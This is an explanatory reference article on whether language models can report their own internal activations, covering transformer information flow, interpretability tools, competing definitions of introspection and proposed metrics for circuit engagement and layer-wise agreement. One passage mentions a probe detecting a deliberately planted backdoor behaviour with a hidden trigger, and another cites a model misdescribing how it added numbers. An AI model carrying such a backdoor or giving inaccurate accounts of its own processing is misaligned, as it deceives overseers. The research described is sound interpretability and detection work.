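# Activation introspection in language models: whether a model can report which of its internal representations are active

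## How a language model's internal states arise and which of them a later word can draw on

Activation introspection is the supposed ability of a large language model to report on its own internal processing in ordinary text, without an outside tool reading the numbers inside the network. For instance, a model with this ability could report which of its internal components had contributed to an answer, or whether its successive layers had favoured the same answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, found mixed evidence on whether models have any such access to themselves.

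The model computes each word of a report at a particular place in the network, and a state with no path to that place cannot influence the word. The network's design determines which paths exist, so identifying the states that cannot influence a word requires no experiment on reports.

### From a prompt to the next word

Most language models today are decoder-only transformers, networks that produce text from left to right, one piece at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model arrives at this answer.

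The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It passes through a stack of blocks, also called layers, and each block adds something to it. If xₘ stands for the vector at one position after block m, then

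xₘ = xₘ₋₁ + attention output + feed-forward output

so the state after any block is the original token vector plus everything that the blocks below have added. These running values, and the intermediate numbers inside each block, are the model's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Attention is the only step at which positions exchange information. Each block has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values (after one more linear step) to the current position's stream. It cannot use later positions. In the Dallas prompt, the last position, "is", can get information about Dallas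 or capitals only through attention. The feed-forward step, often called the MLP, then works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in this step.

After the last block, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software samples a token from them. That token joins the text as a new position and enters at the bottom of the stack, and the cycle repeats.

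### Instruments for reading and changing activations

Single neurons are poor units of description because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that track a recognisable concept and influence related behaviour. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than their activation vectors have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to separate these features. Its encoder maps an activation vector h to a much longer list of coefficients z, and its decoder D reconstructs h from z. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the second term pushes most coefficients to zero. Each nonzero coefficient corresponds to one candidate feature, which people or other models label by looking at the texts that activate it. These labels are interpretations, and the features themselves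 can be duplicated or can differ when training starts from another random seed.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features. They found that "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, it named other state capitals, and when they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, it answered "Sacramento". A more direct route to "Austin" operated alongside the two-step one, and their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the "Texas" state is a good example of one worth reporting, since the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A report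 of it would be hard to judge, because a model that has to explain how it got to "Austin" will probably mention Texas, and knowing the geography is enough to do that.

Experimenters can change a model's activations by adding a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector is a direction that represents a concept, often the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. If the direction is right, the output shifts towards the concept. Several experiments on self-report use concept injection, in which experimenters add a vector in the same way and also ask the model about the injection.

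A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on recorded activations with known labels, without changing the model. It has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned, and g turns the raw result into a prediction. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detected a hidden, deliberately planted bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99% (AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes), although the examples used to train it contained neither the behaviour nor its trigger. A probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but later blocks may never use that information.

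The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies the model's final matrix to the state after an intermediate block. This gives a list of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The lists from early blocks tend to be diffuse, and those from later blocks narrow towards the eventual output. However, intermediate states may not be in the same format as the final state, so an unreadable list is weak evidence that a block holds nothing relevant. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each block.

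To find out whether a model depends on an activation, researchers have to intervene on it. In ablation, they replace the activation with a neutral reference value, such as an average, and measure what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the second run's output moves towards the first's. A large effect is good evidence that the activation plays a causal role. The absence of an effect is harder to interpret, because another pathway may take over when the first one is disrupted.

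### Two routes from an earlier state to a later word

Suppose the model has answered "Austin" and the user asks what went on inside it. The model produces its reply at later positions than the ones where it worked out the answer. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes the two channels that connect the earlier positions to the later ones. Attention carries a state from an earlier position to a later one, always from a lower layer to a higher one. The sampled token carries some information from the top layer back to the bottom.

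Attention in block m at a later position can read earlier positions only through keys and values computed from the states that entered block m there. When the model generates a reply, the results of the higher blocks at earlier positions are already stored in memory, in the KV cache of keys and values, but the lower blocks cannot use them. In *information flow in transformers*, nostalgebraist attributes this limit to training, which processes all positions in a text in parallel, block by block. If block 1 at the second word needed the output of block 32 at the first, the second word would have to wait, and training would lose most of its speed.

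In a model with 32 blocks the arithmetic looks like this:

| State at an earlier position | Blocks that can read it at later positions | Number of blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| after block 8 | 9 to 32 | 24 |
| after block 16 | 17 to 32 | 16 |
| after block 28 | 29 to 32 | 4 |
| after block 31 | 32 | 1 |
| after block 32 | none; only the sampled token gets through | 0 |

Block 29 reads the state after block 28 directly, and blocks 30 to 32 read whatever the residual stream still carries of it. A longer reply doesn't remove this limit, because a position that picks up the state in block 29 can pass it only to block 30 or higher at later positions. Each transfer moves the information up at least one block, so no more transfers are possible once it has passed through block 32, the last one.

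The token channel doesn't have this depth limit, because each token enters at block 1 and passes through the whole network. But it has little capacity. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, as Tirosh and colleagues point out, and those bits must also serve as the next word of the text. A model can work around this limit by writing out its intermediate results over many tokens, as models do when they reason step by step. But anyone can then read those results, so a report based on them requires no special access to the model's interior.

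Later positions can also recompute an earlier state instead of reading it, because the original prompt stays available and they can process it again starting from the lowest layer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an attention head may have to do this even when earlier positions have already found the result, because they found it at a higher layer. A self-report based on recomputation can be accurate, but it comes from the text and would have been the same if the original state had been different.

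### How much the limit matters

The depth limit causes measurable failures in ordinary tasks. When a model answers a two-step question like the one about Dallas, it sometimes resolves the first step too late for the remaining layers to complete the second. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) in which feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of such failures.

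*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example closer to self-report. A user told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken his fishing pole and driven to the bank. The model first treated the bank as a riverside, then said that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there, without acknowledging the change. Work by Lepori and colleagues on the smaller model Gemma2-9B suggests a reason: the state at the word "bank" was ambiguous in the early layers and settled on the river meaning only in later ones. If the model settles the meaning in layer 6, layers 1 to 5 cannot use it at any later word. Newer models make this mistake much less often, so training can work around the limit in specific cases without changing the architecture.

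None of this rules out self-report through attention. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested a 64-layer Qwen model by adding a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 during an earlier turn of the conversation, which left 22 layers above the intervention. The researchers removed the vector before asking the model about it, so only the cached keys and values could carry a trace of it forward. The model still detected it.

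Depth also seems to matter for reports on what a model has learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models to make choices for fictional characters with randomly generated preferences, then asked the models in a separate conversation how much weight each attribute had. When training could alter all the layers of a 40-layer model, it learned to choose well, but the attribute weights it stated did not match its choices. Its reports became much more accurate when training could alter only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. In a 64-layer model, the learned changes that mattered most for the reports were around layer 38, both in versions that reported accurately and in those that didn't. The changes that mattered most for the choices were at layer 38 in the accurate versions and at layer 49 in the others. The researchers hypothesize that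 the preferences have to be present before the layers where the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words operate. Because the preferences were stored in the model's parameters and the questions were asked in a new context, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can read its states at earlier positions. It does suggest that information can arise in too late a layer for the model to put it into words.

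Very early states may be no easier to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They found mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers the readout switched to the token about to be output. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Barez and colleagues put the informative range at about 38% to 92% of the depth. If the same proportions held in the 32-block example, the range would be roughly blocks 12 to 29. A state that first formed in block 28 would then reach later positions just as their own blocks were switching to the next word.

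This affects whether a model could report that its layers agreed on an answer. Agreement here means agreement with the final prediction, which exists only after the last block. Later positions receive that prediction as a single token, without the probabilities of the other candidates. They can compare that token with what attention passes on from, say, block 20, so the design doesn't rule out a rough report, but a precise one looks much harder. A model should be better able to report which circuit was at work when the circuit sits in the lower or middle blocks.

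All this holds for the standard design, but not for every design. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which every layer reads a mixture of all layers' earlier states. On a toy task that required tracking a position through 100 random moves, accuracy rose from 68% to 100%, but the model has to be trained one word at a time. Tirosh and colleagues feed the model's probabilities for its 1,024 most likely next tokens back into it. For most of training, they take those probabilities from a second, already trained model, which keeps that part of training parallel. Running the same blocks several times, another popular modification, does not help in the same way. Mozer and colleagues point out that this makes the stack taller, but a state that depends on the one before it still has to move up the stack at every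 step.

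## What activation introspection means

A model might fail to report an internal state that can influence its later words, and a correct report might not depend on the state it describes. A definition of activation introspection therefore has to specify which reports count. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Me, Myself, and π*, as part of a taxonomy that sorts kinds of introspection by what the model has to compute.

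### The formula, symbol by symbol

The notation comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent in some state chooses an action. For a language model, the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each possible next token, and θ is the model's weights, which determine the policy. The operator f can be any rule that takes these objects and returns an answer, such as "the second word of the reply".

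A model has policy introspection, for a given f, if it can compute this with high accuracy when someone asks:

f(π(a|s), s)

Suppose s is a question about volcanoes and f picks out the second word of the model's answer. The model has to name that word without first answering the question. Naphade and colleagues forbid step-by-step reasoning because a model could otherwise write out its answer and copy the second word from it.

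Mechanistic introspection adds the weights:

f(θ, π(a|s), s)

When f takes both θ and s as inputs, it can describe anything that happens inside the network, including its circuits. Policy introspection is a subset of mechanistic introspection because f does not have to depend on θ.

Activation introspection is one of two mechanistic kinds that the paper describes, and its definition stands in Appendix C.1:

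f(activations(θ, s), π(a|s))

Here activations(θ, s) denotes the model's activations on the text s. Naphade and colleagues describe the ability as monitoring internal processing states "distinct from the output itself". Their examples are predicting, without external probes, how much a given circuit contributes to the output (circuit engagement) and how closely the predictions of intermediate layers match the final one (layer-wise agreement). They liken the ability to interoception, a person's sense of their own body's state.

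The formula, taken literally, covers more than this description, because the last layer's activations already determine the next-word probabilities. An f that used only the last layer and returned the most likely next word would still be a function of the activations. Only the phrase about states distinct from the output excludes ordinary output prediction.

Naphade and colleagues call mechanistic introspection "very limited even in large models", but they report no measurement of it and defer its evaluation for lack of computing budget. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, covers only policy introspection. In its 796 items, models predict a particular word of their coming reply, predict how they would judge an ethical dilemma after long reasoning, identify which of several similar prompts produced a given reply, or write clues from which a fresh copy of the same model has to guess a word.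 Models generally did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021). This result concerns outputs and does not show whether any of these models could tell which of its circuits had been active.

### Predicting an output, stating confidence and reporting weights

Output prediction is easy to mistake for activation introspection, partly because the best-known study of output prediction presented it as introspection. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models hypothetical questions about their own replies, such as what the second character of their response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u".

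Without training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number and kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples contained all the useful information, the second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. On unseen tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. When further training on another model's answers changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour (35.4%) more often than the old (21.7%), although this training included no hypothetical questions about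 its own behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would say and then extracting the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Such outputs are probably too long to simulate before producing the first word. Self-simulation doesn't require access to the process being run. A model can run its usual computation, arrive at "Fuji" and report that the second letter is "u" without representing anything about its layers or circuits.

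Later studies disagree on how far the advantage extends. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than explanations from outside models did, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the cross-training test on questions about how a changed prompt would change an answer. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B predicted itself, and the same held in reverse. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models that read a record of their own past behaviour predicted their results on further tests with a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted those models' results from the same records. Even a clear and general advantage would show only that models have special knowledge of their outputs.

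A statement of confidence has yet another target, the model's representation of its confidence in an answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then chose a confidence class such as "almost certain". The model formed a representation of its confidence at the line break just after the answer, before any text had asked for a rating. Replacing the state at that position with one from a low-confidence trial lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.

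A model's confidence rating is close to activation introspection because it depends on an internal state, but it is a claim about the answer. If a model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, an experimenter can check its ratings by counting how many of the answers are true. A model could pass that check without being able to report correctly where its ratings came from. To test activation introspection, the experimenter could compare the same ratings with the model's internal state after each answer, instead of with the truth.

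Some of a language model's judgements about what it knows may depend on whether it recognises a name, regardless of what it can recall about that person. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features that promote a "can't answer" response by default, and others that suppress those features when a familiar name such as Michael Jordan appears. When they artificially activated the suppressing features for an unfamiliar name, the model made up a sport for that person.

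Weight introspection, the second mechanistic kind in the taxonomy, is written f(θ, π(a|s)). It concerns how the model works in general, regardless of what it is processing now. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests it with a design much like the one Atkinson and colleagues later used on Qwen3. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices of 100 fictional agents, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, but never showed it the random attribute weights behind those choices. They then asked the model to report the weights without making a choice first. Its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights implied by its actual choices. Without the fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.10, so common sense about such choices explains little of the result. When the researchers also trained the model on correct reports for half of the agents, the correlation for the other half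 rose to 0.74.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) extends this with a single add-on to the weights that makes differently fine-tuned models describe the behaviours they have learned. In both studies the model reports something it acquired in training, and the report would be equally true whatever the current conversation was about. The model may also have learned a description of Macbeth's tastes along with the tastes themselves, and may recall that description like any other fact.

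The two mechanistic kinds of introspection differ in whether the report is about the model's activations or its weights (θ). How the report is generated can't distinguish them, because weights affect a reply only through the activations they produce, so every report about weights also depends on activations.

| Ability | Example of a report | What would show the report to be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
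| Predicting one's own output | "The second character of my reply would be u" | The model's actual reply has another second character |
| Stating confidence | "I'm almost certain of this answer" | Answers with this rating often turn out false |
| Weight introspection | "For Macbeth, I weigh ceiling height heavily" | Ceiling height barely affects the model's choices for Macbeth |
| Activation introspection | "My layers disagreed about this answer until late" | Measurements on this input show early agreement |

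### Lindsey's four criteria

The formula specifies what a model must compute, but not how. Lindsey (2026), who was also first author of the Dallas study, sets conditions on both in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The paper holds that a model demonstrates introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria.

To count as introspection, a model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it may say so only because it learned the sentence in training.

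Internality, the third criterion, requires that this causal influence stay inside the model and not pass through text it has already produced. Lindsey gives the example of a model that notices several of its own odd replies and concludes that someone has jailbroken it (tricked it out of its safety training). The conclusion may be correct and useful, but it doesn't meet the criterion, because anyone could have drawn it from the transcript.

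Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires that the model first register a state as its own (later authors speak of a second-order representation) and that its report come from this. Lindsey motivates the criterion with a thought experiment in which an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about" in response to the question, and the stimulation then supplies the last word. The sentence is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model did not recognize its own state until it completed the sentence. Lindsey's experiments, which plant concepts in a model's activations, provide only indirect evidence on this criterion, as Lindsey acknowledges.

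Of the four criteria, the formula of Naphade and colleagues covers accuracy and little else. It omits grounding. Once training has fixed θ, the text s determines the activations, so any function of the activations is also a function of the text, at least on ordinary inputs. A model that reported layer-wise agreement perfectly on a million prompts might be reading its layers, or it might have learned which kinds of question make layers disagree. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these explanations. An experimenter has to change the activations while keeping the text the same, and the formula can't represent such a change because its activations depend only on θ and s.

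The formula only partly requires internality. The ban on step-by-step reasoning keeps a model from working out its answer in writing, and the phrase "without external probes" excludes outside instruments. But s is the whole text so far, which in a conversation includes the model's earlier replies, so a model that inferred its state from those replies would still satisfy the formula. The formula does not require metacognitive representation at all, although the word "monitor" in the accompanying description suggests it.

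Philosophers usually add restrictions that the formula also lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a first-person condition, which excludes any process that gives knowledge of other minds in the same way as one's own. Under the formula, a model could predict its own layer-wise agreement by a method that works equally well for every other model. The encyclopedia also lists a condition of temporal proximity, which limits introspection to what is happening around the time of the report. Under the formula, a model could report on the activations it would have had for a text it has never processed.

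### A wrong explanation of a sum

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths running in parallel. One uses approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They also traced the answer in that same conversation and found that it came from the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to carrying.

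The definition rightly counts this as a failure, because the model reported a procedure that the tracing did not find. This is one exchange with one small model, and "how did you get that?" can be read as a request to show the working, so it doesn't prove that the model couldn't access the information. But it does suggest that such explanations come from the training data. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in that data, and learned to do sums by a separate process that produced these circuits.

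A model that does carry the 1 would probably give the same explanation as Haiku, learned from the same sort of text, but its explanation would be accurate. Under the formula, this model would be introspecting about addition and Haiku would not, although both produced their explanations in the same way. Similarly, a model that adds using the same two paths as Haiku could describe them correctly because it had read about them during training, without any access to its own circuits.

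### Naming the sentiment of a text

The second case causes more trouble because the report does depend on the activations. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single direction in activation space that mostly captures whether a text is positive or negative. Removing that direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from removing it at commas alone, where the model had apparently summarised the sentiment of the preceding words. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports a similar result in newer models. Removing one direction lowered accuracy by 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points in any of the three models tested. That accuracy was measured on a small classifier reading the activations, so the older result is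 better evidence about what a model itself says.

A model that calls a review negative is computing a function of its activations, roughly which side of zero they fall on along one direction. It does this accurately and without an external probe. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that nobody takes sentiment analysis as a sign that a model introspects on its sentiment representations. The model is reporting on the review, not on its activations. Every task a language model performs is a computation over its activations, so if sentiment analysis counted as introspection, translation and arithmetic would too. A definition that requires only accuracy is therefore too broad.

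A report isn't introspective just because the internal state it describes caused it. The sentiment report has that causal link, and so does an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025). An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly says they have a fever. Their body temperature caused them to say so, but they learned of the fever by reading the thermometer.

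Song and colleagues tested a comparable case in language models using temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software samples each token. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it from the same text.

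Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which the process must give more reliable information about the model's internal states than an outsider could get by any process that uses the same amount of computation or less. This rules out the sentiment case, since anyone can read the review and tell that it is negative. It would also rule out the correct explanation of a sum that a model had learned from textbooks, because an outsider could offer the same explanation with no more computation.

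Singh and colleagues accept that such privileged access is necessary for introspection but doubt that it is enough. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very reliable, more so than someone who saw only the text, but it resembles a smoke alarm more than self-knowledge. They compare what the rule lacks to reflection in programming languages, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, in addition to using the values as any program does.

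An experimenter could try to test whether a model can describe its sentiment representation or only use it. The experimenter would add the direction for positive sentiment to the model's activations while it reads a gloomy review, then ask whether the review is positive and whether the model's own representation of the review is positive. A model that can only use the representation will probably answer yes to both questions, because it has one source for both answers. If the model has activation introspection, it could in principle answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

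## What circuit engagement and layer-wise agreement measure

To score a report such as "my layers disagreed until late", an experimenter must compare it with a measured value. Naphade and colleagues don't define their two examples, circuit engagement and layer-wise agreement, so the definitions below are this reference's own. They combine existing measurements, and another experimenter could reasonably make some different choices.

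### Circuit engagement

Naphade and colleagues describe activation introspection in two ways that are not always equivalent. "Circuit engagement" suggests that the model is using a circuit. Their other description, knowing "what internal representations are currently active", suggests only that certain activations are large.

Here, a circuit is active on an input if its activations are well above their usual level, and engaged if the model's answer depends on them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on both true and false statements. It is strongly active, but it can't help the model choose between "true" and "false". Another neuron might have an activation of 0.6 on true statements and 0.2 on false ones. Both values are small, but the model's answer may depend on the difference if later layers amplify it.

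Let M be the margin on a given prompt: the logit of the model's answer minus the logit of a chosen rival. Let M′ be the margin after an experimenter has replaced the circuit's activations with reference values. Then

engagement = (M − M′) / M

Suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 4.0 logits, so "Austin" is about 55 times as probable. The experimenter ablates the circuit from Dallas to Texas, and the lead falls to 1.0, so "Austin" is now only about 2.7 times as probable. Engagement is (4.0 − 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.75, meaning the circuit accounts for 75% of the lead. Barez and colleagues use nearly the same ratio, averaged over many prompts, to score how necessary a set of components is for a behaviour. The definition here uses a single prompt because activation introspection concerns the current input.

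The result is negative if the circuit was reducing the margin, and above 100% if the rival answer scores higher once the circuit is ablated. It becomes unstable when the original margin is close to zero. The shares of different circuits don't have to add up to 100%. If one circuit works only on the output of another, ablating either can remove the whole margin, so both score 100%. Both can score zero if either circuit would be enough by itself.

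*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports real values for a measure close to this definition. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the margin, summed over true statements and their false counterparts. The researchers measured this by giving each neuron the value it had on the opposite version of the same statement.

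Engagement figures depend heavily on the replacement value. For the neuron with an activation of 0.6 on true statements and 0.2 on false ones, setting it to 0.4 removes the distinction, and setting it to 0.2 on a true statement reverses the signal. Setting it to zero, a common way to ablate, goes beyond reversal on a true statement. On a false statement, it moves the neuron further from its "true" value, so the ablation may strengthen the verdict it was supposed to weaken. Ahmad and colleagues show that the other common choices, an average value or a value from another input, also remove different amounts of signal from different prompts. Researchers therefore need to report which replacement they used alongside any engagement figure.

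### Self-repair

Measured engagement can also be too low because later components compensate for the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. In the cases they illustrate, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that had contributed 2.0 logits would appear to have contributed only 0.6.

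The 70% doesn't hold everywhere, so an average correction is of little use for checking a model's report about one answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They illustrate self-repair with a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, so that self-repair amounts to 0.3. They found that the amount of self-repair varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head.

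A well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small shows how much the figure can move. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help to write "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured an average margin of 2.57 between the correct name and the competing one. Removing the three heads lowered it only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then repeated the removal while holding the backups at their original outputs. They also tried this with a different set of eight heads, which their own search method had picked out without using the known list of backups. Their averages imply these engagement values for the three original heads:

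| Intervention | Margin left | Engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the three heads | 2.29 | 11% |
| Also freeze the eight known backups | 1.72 | 33% |
| Instead freeze the eight heads from the search | 1.39 | 46% |

The right value depends on what the compensating components were doing before the ablation. Suppose a circuit adds 3.0 logits to the answer, but removing it lowers the answer's logit by only 1.0. If a backup component was inactive until the ablation and then supplied 2.0 logits, the circuit did contribute 3.0 to the original answer, and the ablation understates its contribution. If instead a later component had been subtracting 2.0 in response to the circuit and stopped when the circuit was removed, 1.0 is a fair figure for the circuit's net contribution.

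Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second account. They weakened the signal of the main neurons in steps and measured 81 later components. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these contributed more to the verdict as the signal weakened. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution should have stayed flat and then jumped. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, whereas Ahmad and colleagues think it has one. Most of their evidence comes from a single true-or-false task. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, so idle backups may still exist elsewhere.

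### Layer-wise agreement

The simplest measure of agreement counts layers. The experimenter applies the logit lens to every layer before the last and notes the top token, tₘ for layer m. If T is the token that the final layer ranks first and L is the number of layers,

agreement = (number of layers m < L with tₘ = T) / (L − 1)

Here is an invented example with eight layers:

| Layer | "The Louvre is a museum in" | "The capital of France is" |
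| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the | the |
| 2 | a | French |
| 3 | art | Paris |
| 4 | France | Paris |
| 5 | Paris | Paris |
| 6 | Paris | Paris |
| 7 | Paris | Paris |
| 8 (final) | Paris | Paris |
| Agreement | 3/7 = 0.43 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The model answers "Paris" to both prompts but reaches that answer in different ways, so the scores can't be worked out from the answer alone. Agreement is therefore a property of the model's processing rather than its output. A model might still be able to report it without introspection, because anyone might guess from the wording that the second question is easier.

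The count doesn't depend on the order of the layers. If "Paris" had led in layers 2 to 4 of the first column and then not again until the last layer, the score would still be 0.43. To measure when the model settled on its answer, an experimenter could also record the layer after which the top token no longer changes, which is layer 5 for the first prompt and layer 3 for the second.

Counting also treats near-ties as complete opposites. Suppose the final layer gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%. An intermediate layer at 51% to 49% agrees with it, and one at 49% to 51% disagrees, although the two layers hardly differ. A version based on divergence compares whole distributions:

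agreement = 1 − average of JS(pₘ, P) over the layers m < L

P is the final distribution, pₘ is the one decoded from layer m, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. The two nearly tied layers now score 0.86 and 0.85. The drawback is that the score depends on confidence as well as the choice of answer. A layer that ranks "Paris" first at 40% gets a lower score when the final layer gives it 99%, even though both favour the same word.

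### What the lenses miss

Both versions depend on the logit lens, which can misread states that aren't yet in the final format. *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) takes only the states at the prompt's first and last tokens and runs them through the remaining layers. On yes-or-no questions, this gave the right answer 84.9% of the time from layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model, while decoding the same layer directly gave the right answer 0.0% of the time. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would be right about half the time, so the direct readout presumably ranked some unrelated token first. Under the counting definition, layer 16 would then disagree with every correct answer.

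SimLens also has a weakness, because the remaining layers keep processing the two states and may be finishing the calculation rather than just revealing a result already present at layer 16. But Ma and colleagues also found that on multiple-choice science questions, a linear probe recovered the answers at much earlier layers than the logit lens did. At least some of the apparent disagreement in middle layers therefore comes from the logit lens.

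The tuned lens reduces the mismatch of formats but introduces a different bias. It is trained to minimise the divergence between the distribution it decodes and the model's final distribution, so using it to measure how close a layer is to the final distribution partly measures how well the training worked. A layer that contains only clues from which a trained map can predict "Paris" will be counted as agreeing. Barez and colleagues note that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. Its results also depend on its training data. After training on the science questions, its best score on the yes-or-no questions was 52.6%.

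Even with a perfect lens, a low agreement score would be ambiguous, because it can mean either that the layers favoured competing answers or that the question took several steps. In the first column of the example, layer 4 favours "France", which counts as disagreement. But "France" may be a step from the Louvre to Paris, just as "Texas" was a step to "Austin". If so, a model that described its processing as harmonious might be right. Looking at the decoded tokens helps, but the experimenter still has to judge which were steps and which were competing answers.

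### Where a circuit ends

Engagement also depends on the method used, because the experimenter must first decide which components belong to the circuit. One automatic procedure, ACDC, tests connections one by one and deletes those whose effect is below a threshold. A lower threshold produces a larger circuit, and the order of testing also affects the result. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all connections from gradients, but it can miss interactions between them. Other methods learn which parts to remove, and their results can change with the training settings. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, so some relevant components usually remain outside it.

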